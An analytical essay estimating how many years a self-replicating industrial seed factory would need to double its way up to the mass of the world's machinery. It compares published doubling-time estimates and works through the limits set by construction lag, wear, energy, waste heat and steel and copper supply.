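The oldest of these figures is one year, which NASA's team called a "strawman". The team's summer study, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, lasted less than ten weeks. According to Freitas and Merkle, the team chose a replication time of one year for much the same reasons that it chose a mass of 100 tonnes, which included the figures in earlier studies. It then worked out what equipment a factory would need to replicate that fast, so the design is not evidence that the factory would do so.

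Freitas's interstellar seed weighed only a little over four times as much as the lunar one, but it would take about 54 years to replicate. At that rate, 27 doublings would take about 1,450 years. Freitas worked on both designs within a year or so, which suggests that designers could choose replication times quite freely.

### A year from input-output tables

Binder's estimate has a much better foundation, because it starts from records of what each industry uses. Let x be a list of what every industry produces in a year. Making x uses up materials and parts, written Ax, and wears out equipment that somebody has to replace, written Dx. Industries also need a stock of equipment, Bx, to produce x at all. If everything grows at a rate g, they must add gBx to that stock each year. When nobody consumes anything, these three uses take the whole output:

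x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The fastest steady growth comes from the mix of industries that lets all of them expand at the same rate g. (The designers of the lunar factory met the same condition on a small scale. Freitas and Zachary note that its chemical, fabrication and assembly sectors must all grow at the same relative rate.)

Suppose there is only one industry, and that making a tonne of machinery a year uses up 0.5 tonnes of machinery as materials and parts, wears out 0.1 tonnes, and requires 0.5 tonnes in place. That leaves 0.4 tonnes a year to add to a stock of 0.5 tonnes, so the growth rate g is 0.8 per year and the stock doubles every ten months. Halving the machinery needed in place would double the growth rate. Free labour enters the equation only through the robots and computers that supply it.

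Binder's full calculation adds those robots and computers, costlier mining and energy, and construction delays. It gives a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, and nine months if they run every hour of the week. An automated economy would probably fall between the two. These figures assume that all output is reinvested. Binder finds that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months, and that an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would take closer to two years than one. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes the growth rate, because they would be a small fraction of the economy's output.

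These estimates assume the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. Binder has since reworked the tables for an economy in which robots and computing do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the wage. Companies would then have no use for offices, drivers' cabs or payroll departments, and removing them brings the doubling time to about nine and a half months. AI managers might also bring average plants closer to the best ones. Firms would build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine soon becomes a negligible part of the stock and there is little value in making it last 30 years.

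The last change is to go back to older methods. A steel mill of 1947 employed far more people than a modern one but used less equipment per tonne of steel, which is preferable when robot labour is cheap. For goods that have stayed comparable, such as aluminium, Binder allows American production methods from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. With the various changes combined, his central range is a doubling every four to eight months, so 27 doublings would take 9 to 18 years.

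That range is less certain than the estimate of about a year, which holds up reasonably well when Binder applies the same method to other advanced economies. He is most confident about the offices. The gain from flimsier machines depends on rough guesses about how far engineers could cut each kind of equipment, and he has not recalculated how the new methods would affect the supply of ores and fuel.

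### A year by rougher means

In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar starting point in two ways. One is a cruder version of the input-output calculation. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of buildings and equipment they owned, so they would need about two years to produce their own capital. AI management might cut this by a factor of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar ignore the cost of labour because they expect factories working day and night to more than make up for it, and they arrive at one year or less.

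The other way to estimate the doubling time is to ask how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. This isn't the doubling time, because the robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. If firms spread the factory's cost over ten years, that charge would be ten times higher in a system that doubled every year, which would have to recover the cost in one year.

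Suppose that $20,000 of the robot's price is the charge for the factory. For a doubling time of T years, the charge rises to $200,000/T, and the robot's total cost is $80,000 + $200,000/T. The robot earns $240,000 × T in that time. The two are equal when T is about 1.1 years, more than twice the simple payback time. Davidson and Hadshar's correction moves their estimate to between one and two years, but they bring it back to a year or less because AI would also do the office work that makes up part of a robot's cost. They give this method less weight than the other.

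The paper's main text says that the first doublings would take about a year rather than a month or a decade, but the appendix that supports it ends by saying "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades". A 100-tonne seed would reach the mass of the world's industry in 27 years if each doubling took one year, and in 81 years if each took three.

### How fast machines multiply now

No existing stock of machinery doubles every year. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and at that rate 27 doublings would take 162 years. The metal footprint of all machinery doubles in about 17 years.

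These rates reflect how many machines people want to buy and staff, so they are weak evidence of how fast machines could copy themselves. Goods in heavy demand grow faster. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled roughly every two years. In 1981, Freitas and Zachary reported that Fanuc expected its new robot factory to make $70 million of goods in its first year and $300 million a year within five. Output would double about every 2.4 years, while the workforce would only double over the whole period.

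But all of these products grew inside a much larger economy, which supplied the glass, copper and machine tools. A seed factory would lose that advantage once it outgrew its suppliers, so quick growth in one product is weak evidence of how quickly the later doublings would happen.

### Days or weeks

Davidson and Hadshar argue, partly by analogy with animals, that doublings could eventually take days or weeks. At 29°C, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, two flies would become 202 in eight days, which is 6.7 doublings, or one every 1.2 days. Rat populations in good conditions double in about six weeks. Bacteria double faster than either, but Davidson and Hadshar prefer the comparison with animals that have brains, since a useful replicator would have to do complicated work. In the podcast conversation *When will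 AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling.

One objection to the comparison with flies is that a fly in a laboratory bottle eats yeast and sugar made by other organisms. In the terms used for seed factories, its closure is low. Duckweed, a small floating plant, avoids this objection because it builds itself from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals, and it can double in a few days. Evolution did not select for the shortest possible doubling time, so engineers might achieve a shorter one.

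The more serious difficulty is that no organism makes steel parts or computer chips. Duckweed consists mostly of water and a few common elements, and it grows at the temperature of a pond. It is good evidence that some physical system can double in days, but weaker evidence that a system of lathes and furnaces could. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that fast replicators would multiply first and then, on instructions from AI, stop copying themselves and build the more complex machines. They expect this only at the end of a long development towards atomic-scale machines.

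### Five weeks from a small machine shop

The shortest estimate that relies on ordinary metalworking comes from Feynman (2024), *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, which describes the 50 kg Autofac. Feynman took the cost of the tools in a normal machine shop, subtracted the cost of the steel, and treated the rest as wages. This overstates the labour, because prices also cover transport, marketing and profit. He estimated that one machinist would need about a year to build another shop, and a professional machinist he asked agreed.

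He then made three adjustments:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years

The factor of 1/5 comes from making every machine a fifth of normal size, the 1/4 from a robot working around the clock, and the 2 from the robot being clumsier than a person. A tenth of a year is about five weeks.

The size factor works because a small tool moves as fast as a large one over a shorter distance. If a cutter's speed stays fixed and everything else shrinks fivefold, each pass takes a fifth of the time. The cut is narrower and shallower, so the cutter removes 25 times less metal each second, but the parts have 125 times less volume. The machine therefore works through its own mass five times faster. Feynman says that strain, stiffness and accuracy stay the same in proportion. Furnaces and electric motors don't shrink as well, but he estimates that they are a small part of the shop.

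The factor for clumsiness is the weakest of the three. In a comment on Feynman's essay, a reader who had worked at a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its machining described the work people still did there. The machines often ran unattended for six hours or more. But operators had to change the cutting edges once or twice a shift and then spend 30 to 60 minutes getting the dimensions right again, and sometimes had to clear tangled metal shavings every 15 minutes. Feynman thinks a pair of robot arms could do all these jobs. If the arms took four times as long as a machinist instead of twice as long, the doubling time would be ten weeks.

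He also counts on machines needing less help as they multiply. An Autofac would ask a person about any problem it couldn't solve, and the answer would go to all the others. The number of new problems per machine has to fall faster than the number of machines rises, which Feynman calls "a hope and only a hope".

The five-week doubling time also covers only the metalworking. Each copy needs a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, containing electronics and other parts that the Autofac can't make. Another reader objected that most of the effort of building the machine goes into that kilogram, and Feynman agreed that such parts are worth far more per kilogram than steel. Reaching 13 Gt would take 260 billion Autofacs, with 260 million tonnes of starter packs. The makers of the packs would also have to double production every five weeks, and nothing in the estimate explains how a chip factory could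 do that.

### Replication time and mass

Freitas and Merkle looked for a general rule. They plotted replication time against mass for 126 biological species and nine self-replicating machines, some real and some only proposed, and fitted the line

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is in seconds and M is in kilograms. A replicator 16 times heavier takes twice as long. For a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kg the formula gives 53 minutes, and for a 1-milligram insect about six and a half days, both of which are sensible.

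The formula does much worse for machines. For the 100-tonne lunar factory it gives a doubling time of ten years, while NASA assumed one. For the interstellar seed it gives 14.5 years, while the proposal says 54. The 20 kg desert machines of Lackner and Wendt double about three times faster than the line predicts. Freitas and Merkle nevertheless write that all three lie close to the line. Errors of this size are easy to overlook on a chart that covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass, but a tenfold error in the doubling time makes the schedule wrong by the same factor.

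The machines are not independent evidence either, because most had never been built and their replication times were design assumptions, like NASA's year. Freitas and Merkle add that a machine's speed depends on how many parts it has and how much of its work other systems do, and that nobody has fully investigated whether the biological rule applies to machines. It may not, because biologists explain the fourth root by the branching networks that carry food through a body, whereas engines and electric motors follow a cube root, the same rule Feynman uses when he divides length and time by five.

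Freitas and Merkle expected replicators to make commercial sense only on a microscopic scale. A millionfold expansion takes 20 doublings, so a machine that doubles in a month or a year would need roughly 2 to 20 years. During that time its owner would have nothing to sell and would have to pay skilled people to operate it by remote control, and by the end the factory might be obsolete. A microscopic replicator might copy itself in 1,000 seconds. (They put the millionfold expansion at 200,000 seconds in that case, but 20 doublings of 1,000 seconds each come to 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.) Their argument against larger machines is weaker if AI operates them, because wages were a large part of the cost of waiting.

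### Size against speed

A smaller seed needs more doublings but can finish sooner if it doubles faster. The table compares three seeds growing to 13 Gt, with the doubling times their designers gave and those calculated from Freitas and Merkle's formula.

| Seed | Doublings | Designer's doubling time | Total | Fourth-root doubling time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autofac, 50 kg | 37.9 | 5 weeks | 3.6 years | 1.5 years | 57 years |
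| Machine shop with robots, 6.25 t | 31.0 | 25 weeks | 14.8 years | 5 years | 155 years |
| Machine shop with a machinist, 6.25 t | 31.0 | 1 year | 31 years | 5 years | 155 years |
| NASA lunar factory, 100 t | 27.0 | 1 year | 27 years | 10 years | 270 years |

The two machine shops are the same shop, run by a machinist in one case and a robot in the other. Feynman compares against the robot version. Replacing the machinist with a robot, without making anything smaller, accounts for half of the gap between 31 years and 3.6 years.

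Dividing every length by X adds 3 × log₂X doublings and divides the doubling time by X. For X = 5, that means about seven more doublings, each a fifth as long. The number of extra doublings grows slowly with X while the time saved grows quickly, so the smaller machine reaches the target much sooner. It is still faster under the fourth-root rule, where a 125-fold cut in mass shortens the doubling time from 25 weeks to about 7.5, and the Autofac reaches the target in 5.4 years.

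The Autofac catches up with the larger shop after 44 weeks. The shop starts out 125 times heavier, a lead of seven doublings, but the Autofac gains 0.16 of a doubling on it every week. Feynman made this comparison in reply to a reader who wanted a much larger seed, with room for better alloys and carbide tools. By his rounded figures, the Autofacs weigh 50,000 kg after one year and the shops weigh 25,000 kg. After two years, the Autofacs weigh 50 million kg and the shops weigh 100,000 kg.

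Small machines with the same total mass as the world's industry could not do all its work, since a shed a metre across can't make a ship's engine. Feynman proposes doing nearly all the copying at the smallest size, then having the Autofacs build larger ones, which build larger ones still. Even if the return to full size took a year, the whole schedule would take 4.6 years, ten years less than the full-sized shop would need.

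The advantage of small machines stops growing when some process no longer works at a smaller scale. Feynman stopped at one-fifth size because going smaller would require watchmakers' techniques. His steel mill could not shrink even that far, because a small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly. A small machine that works faster also needs more power for its weight: the Autofac would draw 60 watts per kilogram, compared with 17 for the lunar seed. Shrinking therefore speeds up the metalworking, but a complete seed would include other equipment that can't be sped up this way. If the slowest essential part of the system takes a year to double, the whole system can't double faster than that.

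### Doubling times that shorten

Every figure so far assumes that the doubling time stays the same. Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it, and the doubling time of a replicating system might fall in the same way. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before the cost halves:

| Sector | Doublings of production to halve the cost |
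|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

They treat the chips as an outlier, and the figure for robots comes from an investment firm that doesn't publish its data. Their own range is one to five doublings. They argue that the system can grow twice as fast if machines cost half as much to make.

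Take a seed that needs a year for its first doubling and halves its doubling time after every three. Each step is then 0.794 times as long as the one before, because 0.794³ is 0.5. The first three doublings take 1, 0.79 and 0.63 years, or 2.42 years in all. The next three take half of that, 1.21 years, and the three after take 0.61. Twenty-seven doublings are nine such groups, so the total is

2.42 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/256) = 4.8 years

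instead of 27. Half of the time goes on the first three doublings, when the system grows from 100 to 800 tonnes, and the last doubling, from 6.7 to 13.4 Gt, takes less than a day.

The total depends heavily on the rate of learning and on whether anything stops it:

| Doubling time halves after every | Total for 27 doublings | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 2 years | half a second |
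| 3 doublings | 4.8 years | 22 hours |
| 3 doublings, but never falls below 5 weeks | 6 years | 5 weeks |
| 3 doublings, but never falls below 6 months | 14.4 years | 6 months |
| 5 doublings | 7.5 years | 10 days |
| 10 doublings | 12.6 years | 2 months |
| Never | 27 years | 1 year |

Nobody could add 6.7 Gt of machinery in half a second, so a learning curve can't continue indefinitely. Davidson and Hadshar run into the same problem when they suppose that the number of humanoid robots grows from under 100,000 to 10¹⁴, which 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power. Their median case ends with a doubling time of a few hours, and their aggressive one with less than a second. They take this as support for doubling times of days or weeks, but it is better evidence that some other limit would take over first. Even if the doubling time could never fall below five weeks, the total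 would still be only 6 years.

Whether a small seed would learn at this rate depends on whose production counts, because a learning curve starts from everything an industry has ever made. Humanoid robots are new, so a seed that made thousands of them might soon double the world's total. But the world has long made lathes, furnaces and motors, so a seed that grows from 100 to 200 tonnes of ordinary machinery adds almost nothing to what is already known about making it.

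Suppose the world has made 13 Gt of machinery, which is too low because it leaves out everything scrapped. The seed would double that total only once, at the end of its 27 doublings. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings of the world's total, the seed would reach its target in 26.7 years, less than four months sooner than with no learning. If the same curve applies to the seed's own production, the seed would take 4.8 years. Davidson and Hadshar use the learning curve for humanoid robots in their calculation. They call leaving out factories and other machines a large uncertainty, because one type of equipment with a poor learning curve could slow everything else.

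The history of the American economy is another reason for caution. Binder calculated how fast it could have reproduced itself with free labour at several dates since 1947, and found that the rate has more than halved. Over those seven decades, firms used their growing experience to save labour, usually by adding machinery, so output per worker rose and output per unit of machinery fell. Learning curves measure falling costs, and in this period costs fell while replication slowed.

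The reply is that firms were responding to high wages, and would try to use less equipment once labour was cheap. That seems right, and Binder's four to eight months already includes some of the gain from that change. AI researchers might also improve machines without waiting for production to grow. Some of the figures in Davidson and Hadshar's table relate cost to research spending, on the assumption that research would double each time the robots did. If AI made research plentiful, a seed of 100 tonnes could start with designs much better than today's, and its first doubling might take less than a year. Better starting designs would help a small seed more than any learning curve would, because they would shorten the early doublings, when the seed has too little experience to learn from.

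## What would lengthen the schedule

A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year could probably keep up that pace until it weighed 13 Gt. A seed that doubled every week or every day could not, because its last 8 to 11 doublings would use steel faster than the world now makes it. Construction lag and wear also slow growth from the start, whereas energy and metals limit it only once the system is large.

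### Construction lag

A machine adds nothing to growth until somebody has made its parts, put them together and switched it on. Binder models this construction lag with an economy that has only one industry. Its working capital K grows at the rate

dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

where a is the mass of new machinery that a tonne of machinery makes per year, and L is the lag. The machines that start work today are the output of the capital that was working a time L ago, when there was less of it.

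If the capital grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller at that earlier time by a factor of e^(−gL), so

g = a × e^(−gL)

Here g appears on both sides, and solving for it takes the Lambert function W. W(x) is the number w that satisfies w × e^w = x, so W(2.718) is 1. Multiplying both sides of the equation by L × e^(gL) gives gL × e^(gL) = aL. That makes gL equal to W(aL), and

g = W(aL) / L

In doubling times, the same equation reads T = T₀ × 2^(L/T), where T₀ is the doubling time without a lag.

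Suppose a system would double every week if new machines started work at once, so a is 0.693 per week. With a one-week lag, W(0.693) is 0.444, and the system doubles every 1.6 weeks. With a two-week lag it doubles every two weeks, since the second form gives 1 × 2^(2/2) = 2.

| Doubling time without lag | With a 1-week lag | With a 1-month lag | With a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.7 days | 9.4 days | 35 days |
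| 1 week | 11 days | 20 days | 59 days |
| 1 month | 35 days | 47 days | 103 days |
| 1 year | 1.01 years | 1.06 years | 1.30 years |

A lag slows growth little when it is much shorter than the doubling time. When it is much longer, it matters more than the speed of the machines, because the growth rate then depends on that speed only through its logarithm. With a six-month lag, machines that work seven times faster cut the doubling time only from 59 days to 35. Even with the faster machines, 27 doublings take 2.6 years, compared with 27 days if there were no lag.

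Most factories take one to two years to build, according to Binder, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The effective lag is about half the construction time, since the last materials arrive just before the factory opens. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months, for an effective lag of two or three months. For very light plants designed to last only a year, he estimates two to three weeks in most cases and up to five weeks for aluminium cells and porcelain kilns, whose linings crack if they heat up too fast.

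Some of the doubling times in the previous section already include a lag, so adding another would count it twice. Binder's 1.2 years includes a lag of one month for equipment and six for buildings. In the model above, a 6.3-month lag accounts for the whole difference between the 8.3-month and 12-month figures for NASA's lunar factory. Feynman's five weeks includes a lag because an Autofac finishes its copy before the copy starts work.

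Forethought's note gives the time robots take to make more robots as one reason industry would accelerate more slowly than AI software. The lag model supports this. It also gives small machines an advantage, because a metre-wide shed needs no foundations.

### Wear

If machines fail at a rate d, the growth rate falls from a to a − d. Freitas and Merkle write the same equation for replicators as births minus deaths, and the population shrinks if deaths outnumber births.

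A system that would double in one year without wear has a growth rate a of 0.693 per year. If it loses 10 per cent of its machines a year, the rate falls to 0.593 and it doubles in 1.17 years, so 27 doublings take nearly 32 years instead of 27. A system that would double in a week has an a of 36 per year, so the same wear adds only 28 minutes to each doubling. A system that would double in five years takes 18 years to double with this wear, and one that would need more than 6.9 years without wear never grows.

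Ten per cent a year is a reasonable figure for wear. In the American data that Binder uses, equipment loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 per cent. Part of that loss is obsolescence rather than physical wear, but machines that run constantly may wear out faster. Binder finds that if wear rose in proportion to output, factories running every hour of the week would grow about 9 percentage points a year more slowly. That would lengthen a nine-month doubling time by about a month.

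If every machine lasted exactly 20 years, failures would barely slow a system that doubled yearly, because the machines failing in any year would be about a millionth as many as the new ones. Losing a constant share of all machines each year would slow growth more, because new machines would fail as well as old ones.

Cheap machines with short lives therefore suit only a fast system. A machine that lasts one year makes 36 times its own mass in a system that would double weekly if nothing wore out. In a system that would double yearly, it makes only 0.69 times its own mass, so the stock would shrink.

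### Room to grow

Freitas and Merkle write that exponential growth continues only while replicators have plentiful materials, energy and information, somewhere to put their waste, and room to spread, and last long enough to reproduce.

Room runs out quickly if every copy stands next to its parent. A square factory has only four sides, and once neighbours occupy them it has nowhere to put another copy. Freitas and Merkle cite an analysis in which square units double for four generations, after which only those at the edge can reproduce. In one layout the number after n generations is

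P = 2n² − 6n + 8

which gives 16 units after four generations, exactly as doubling would, but only 1,304 after 27. Reaching 130 million units would take about 8,060 generations, or eight thousand years at one a year.

The owner could remedy this by shipping every new factory to its own site for the first 20 generations. That would create about a million sites, each needing to grow only 124-fold. Growing outwards from these sites would take a little over nine generations, making the total about 29 instead of 27. Shipping would add some delay, but far less than growth at a single edge would.

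Population biologists describe growth towards a ceiling with the logistic equation, in which the growth rate per individual falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling is twice the target, reaching the target takes one extra doubling time at the initial rate. If the ceiling is only 1 per cent above the target, it takes 6.7 extra. A ceiling therefore matters little unless it lies close to the target, so the delay from limits on energy and metals depends on how high those limits are.

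### Energy

A system of mass M that doubles every T adds M × ln 2 / T of new machinery per unit of time. If each kilogram takes an energy e to make, the power it needs is

P = M × (ln 2 / T) × e

A fair round figure for e is 30 MJ/kg, about the energy in a litre of petrol. The materials database that Binder uses gives 13 MJ/kg for carbon steel, 37 for copper and 76 for aluminium. His design for an aluminium smelting cell works out at 22 MJ/kg, excluding its concrete base.

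The table shows what a 100-tonne seed would need once it had grown to 13 Gt. The world now uses about 20 terawatts (TW) of energy, up from the 12 TW that *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives for 1998. The land area is based on solar panels that deliver 40 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, Binder's figure for a sunny site.

| Doubling time | Power at 13 Gt | Share of present world energy use | Share of the world's land under panels | Doublings before it outgrows present world energy use |
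|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 TW | just under half | 0.1 per cent | 28.2 (after the target) |
| 1 month | 100 TW | 5 times | 1.7 per cent | 24.6 |
| 1 week | 450 TW | 22 times | 7.5 per cent | 22.5 |
| 1 day | 3,100 TW | 160 times | 52 per cent | 19.7 |

Making 13 Gt of machinery at 30 MJ/kg takes as much energy as the world uses in a little over seven months. Faster doubling doesn't change this total, but it requires supplying the energy in less time. The early doublings are easy to power. A 100-tonne seed that doubles daily needs 24 megawatts, which a large factory can buy from the grid.

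The estimate of 30 MJ/kg may be too low. The NASA seed would draw 17 watts per kilogram for a year to make its own mass, or about 540 MJ/kg. An Autofac would draw 60 watts per kilogram for five weeks, or about 180 MJ/kg, even though it would start from steel already smelted elsewhere. At 180 MJ/kg, every figure in the last column would fall by 2.6 doublings. At 540 MJ/kg, they would fall by 4.2, and even a system that doubled yearly would pass present world energy use three doublings before the target. The lunar figure is a poor guide to industry on Earth, which starts from rich ores, but the Autofac figure is harder to dismiss.

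A system that has outgrown the grid must build its own power supply. Binder compares industries by payback time, the time an industry's equipment needs to make enough output to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. Oil and gas extraction has the longest, at about 41 days, followed by electricity at 30 and machine tools at 29, while iron and steel needs only 18. Each payback time limits the growth of the whole economy, so energy sets the tightest limit. The economy grows more slowly than even that limit allows, because it needs all its industries at once. If energy were free, Binder's economy would double in five and a half months instead of seven.

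Generating all electricity from today's solar panels would raise the payback time for power to 1.6 years and the doubling time of the economy to about 17 months. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, but Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and the effect on the climate would limit how much coal and gas could be burned.

Binder sketched a solar panel to find out how fast a power supply could grow if engineers designed it for speed. The panel resembles the plastic film farmers spread over fields, weighs about 100 grams per square metre, lies on the ground and lasts one year. With batteries and 1,000 km of transmission line, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Adding the energy that goes into the factories gives a doubling time of 13 days, and allowing for the time to build those factories raises it to 16. Even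 if every link in the supply chain added 12 days of transport, the system would double in about a month or less.

These are estimates on paper, and they depend on perovskite tandem cells, a type of thin solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder also notes that robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than power plants, so they might be slower. His result suggests that energy alone doesn't rule out a monthly doubling time, but does rule out a daily one for any system that has to power itself from the Sun across long distances. A weekly doubling time would be possible only if the panels stood beside the factories and delays were very short.

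The existing economy would respond much more slowly, because it has to build new power stations with the equipment it already has. In Binder's model of that transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that machinery and primary metals double in months. A seed that relied on the public grid could therefore find plenty of machine tools for sale but too little power to run them.

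### Waste heat

All the energy machines use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes the climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who calculated in 1961 that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, people would produce heat comparable with incoming sunlight in less than two hundred years. At present, waste heat has a negligible effect on global temperature compared with carbon emissions.

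In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) calculated how waste heat would limit ecophagy, in which a swarm of microscopic robots turns living matter into copies of itself. A warm surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. At T kelvin, the Earth's surface sheds about 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts, and sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The difference is the heat that machines can add at that temperature.

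By this formula the Earth would be at 281 K without machines, and about 10,000 TW of heat from machines would warm it by 4°C. Freitas assumed that the robots would use 100 MJ for each kilogram they built, so converting the biosphere without exceeding that warming would take about 20 months.

Once the robots reach the heat limit, their power can't rise, and each doubling takes about twice as long as the last because it needs twice the energy. In one of Freitas's examples, the robots copy themselves every 100 seconds and the planet is allowed to warm to 27°C. They reach the limit when their total mass is 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of the living matter on Earth. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months, instead of the 28 minutes they would take without the limit.

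A seed factory would reach its target mass before it met this limit, because the target is much lighter than the biosphere. At 30 MJ/kg and a daily doubling, it would produce 10,000 TW of heat only at about 40 Gt, three times the mass of the target. A factory that doubled more slowly would need even more mass to produce that much heat.

Warming of 4°C is a disaster by most standards, and Freitas's formula leaves out greenhouse gases, which would add to it. A 13 Gt factory doubling daily would use 3,100 TW, about 6 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is more than the roughly 4 watts that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would add. This heating would last only a few days if growth stopped at the target, and the oceans could absorb that much heat with almost no change in temperature. Solar panels would add less heat than other sources, because the ground beneath them would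 have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

For machinery alone, waste heat affects none of the 27 doublings, except perhaps the last one or two of a daily schedule. It would become dangerous if the doubling continued. A system that weighed 13 Gt and kept doubling weekly would use about 120,000 TW eight weeks later, which is as much power as the Earth absorbs from sunlight.

### Metals

Steel would run short before energy does. The off-road vehicle in Matitia's inventory is 89 per cent iron and steel. At that share, 13 Gt of machinery would contain about 11.6 Gt of iron and steel. People added about 1.56 Gt of steel to the stock in 2011, the year of Aguilar Hernandez's data. At that rate, making the steel for the whole target would take more than seven years, even if nobody else used any.

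Scrap would help only a little. If machines last 20 years and everything else made of steel lasts 50, as assumed earlier, about 0.36 Gt of steel goes out of use each year. The 35 Gt still in use is three times the amount needed to reach the target, but most of it is in buildings and bridges.

The table shows how many doublings a 100-tonne seed could complete before it used each supply faster than the world now produces it. For copper, the calculation is based on machinery that is 1 per cent copper and mines that produce 23 million tonnes a year, the figure Binder uses.

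| Doubling time | Scrap steel | New steel | Mined copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22.5 | 24.6 | 25.0 |
| 1 month | 18.9 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| 1 week | 16.8 | 18.9 | 19.3 |
| 1 day | 14.0 | 16.1 | 16.5 |

World steel output has grown since 2011, but a 20 per cent increase would add only a quarter of a doubling to each figure for new steel. A small actor also could not buy the world's whole output. If it bought 1 per cent, the seed would reach the limit 6.6 doublings sooner. A system that doubled daily would then run short of steel after nine and a half doublings, when it weighed about 70,000 tonnes.

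These limits apply to the rate of supply; known reserves hold more than enough metal. Iron reserves contain about 87 Gt, seven times what the target needs. Copper reserves are 980 million tonnes, and the target would need 130 million if its machinery were 1 per cent copper. An actor could therefore open its own mines and mills, and the mass of that equipment would count towards the growing system. Its growth would then depend again on lag, in this case the time needed to build mines.

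Ores get poorer as people mine more of them. Average copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now. Binder estimates that doubling the economy would push the poorest ore in use down to about 0.37 per cent, and that an economy ten times as large would push it to 0.15 per cent and need about three times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, most copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times more energy. Manufacturers would probably switch to aluminium for most wiring before that point. Binder adds that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth very little.

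Building the power supply would also take metal. Binder's fast solar power system would contain 2.8 Gt of iron at 100 TW, the power needed for a monthly doubling at the target mass of 13 Gt. A weekly doubling would need 450 TW and about 12 Gt of iron, nearly the target mass itself. A daily doubling would need 3,100 TW and almost all the known iron reserves. The solar cells would exhaust the reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 TW, though iodine is also available from seawater, and Binder thinks cells without caesium should be possible.

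A replicator that gathers its own elements has to wait for the scarcest one. Freitas estimated that a shortage of sulphur could make his microscopic robots up to 41 times slower, though he thought design changes could avoid similar delays from phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine.

### Which speeds could last

Suppose the system grows exponentially until it uses all the energy or all the steel that the world now produces, and from then on adds machinery at a constant rate. The time for a 100-tonne seed to reach 13 Gt is then:

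| Doubling time at the start | No limit | Energy capped at 20 TW | Steel capped at 1.56 Gt a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 27 days | 8 months | 7.5 years |
| 1 week | 6 months | 12 months | 7.7 years |
| 1 month | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 9 years |
| 1 year | 27 years | 27 years | 31 years |

The caps are too loose because they let the system take everything the world produces, and too strict because they stop it from building any mills or power stations, which is the main thing a replicating system would do.

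A factory that doubled every year could keep that pace until it reached the mass of the world's industry. Energy use of 30 MJ/kg would never stop it, and steel would become a problem only in the last two and a half doublings, when the owner would have years to open mines. A factory that doubled every month would need more steel than the world now produces in its last six doublings. It could keep its pace if an automated industry could build mines, mills and solar fields in a few weeks, which Binder's estimates allow but nobody has tried. Weekly doubling could last for about 19 doublings and daily doubling for about 16, or fewer if the owner could buy only a small part of the world's steel. Even those early doublings assume lags of days or hours, since a one-week lag alone would stretch a daily doubling to 3.7 days.

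For any fast seed, most of the schedule therefore depends on the last six doublings, from about 0.2 Gt to 13 Gt. They would take six months at one month each, three years at six months each, and six years at a year each.

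## What would shorten the schedule

An actor might not need all 26 or 27 doublings between a 100-tonne seed and the mass of the world's machinery. It could skip some of the last ones, because a fast-growing system makes as much machinery per year as the rest of the world well before it has as much. It could skip most of the early ones by buying existing machinery.

### Matching the world's output first

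Jiang and colleagues estimate that the new machinery that firms and governments bought in 2019 had a metal footprint of 0.7 Gt, compared with 7.3 Gt for all machinery in service. At that rate, the world takes about ten years to make as much machinery as it has. A system that doubles every year needs only one year, so it can match the world's production with far less machinery.

A system of mass M that doubles every T years adds M × ln 2 / T of machinery a year. Output parity is the moment when this reaches 0.7 Gt a year, so the system then weighs

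M = 0.7 Gt × T / ln 2

with T in years. For a doubling time of one year this is 1.0 Gt, which is 2.9 doublings short of 7.3 Gt. The table starts from a 100-tonne seed, which needs 26.1 doublings to reach 7.3 Gt.

| Doubling time | Mass at output parity | Doublings to output parity | Doublings left to mass parity | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.8 million t | 14.8 | 11.4 | 11 days |
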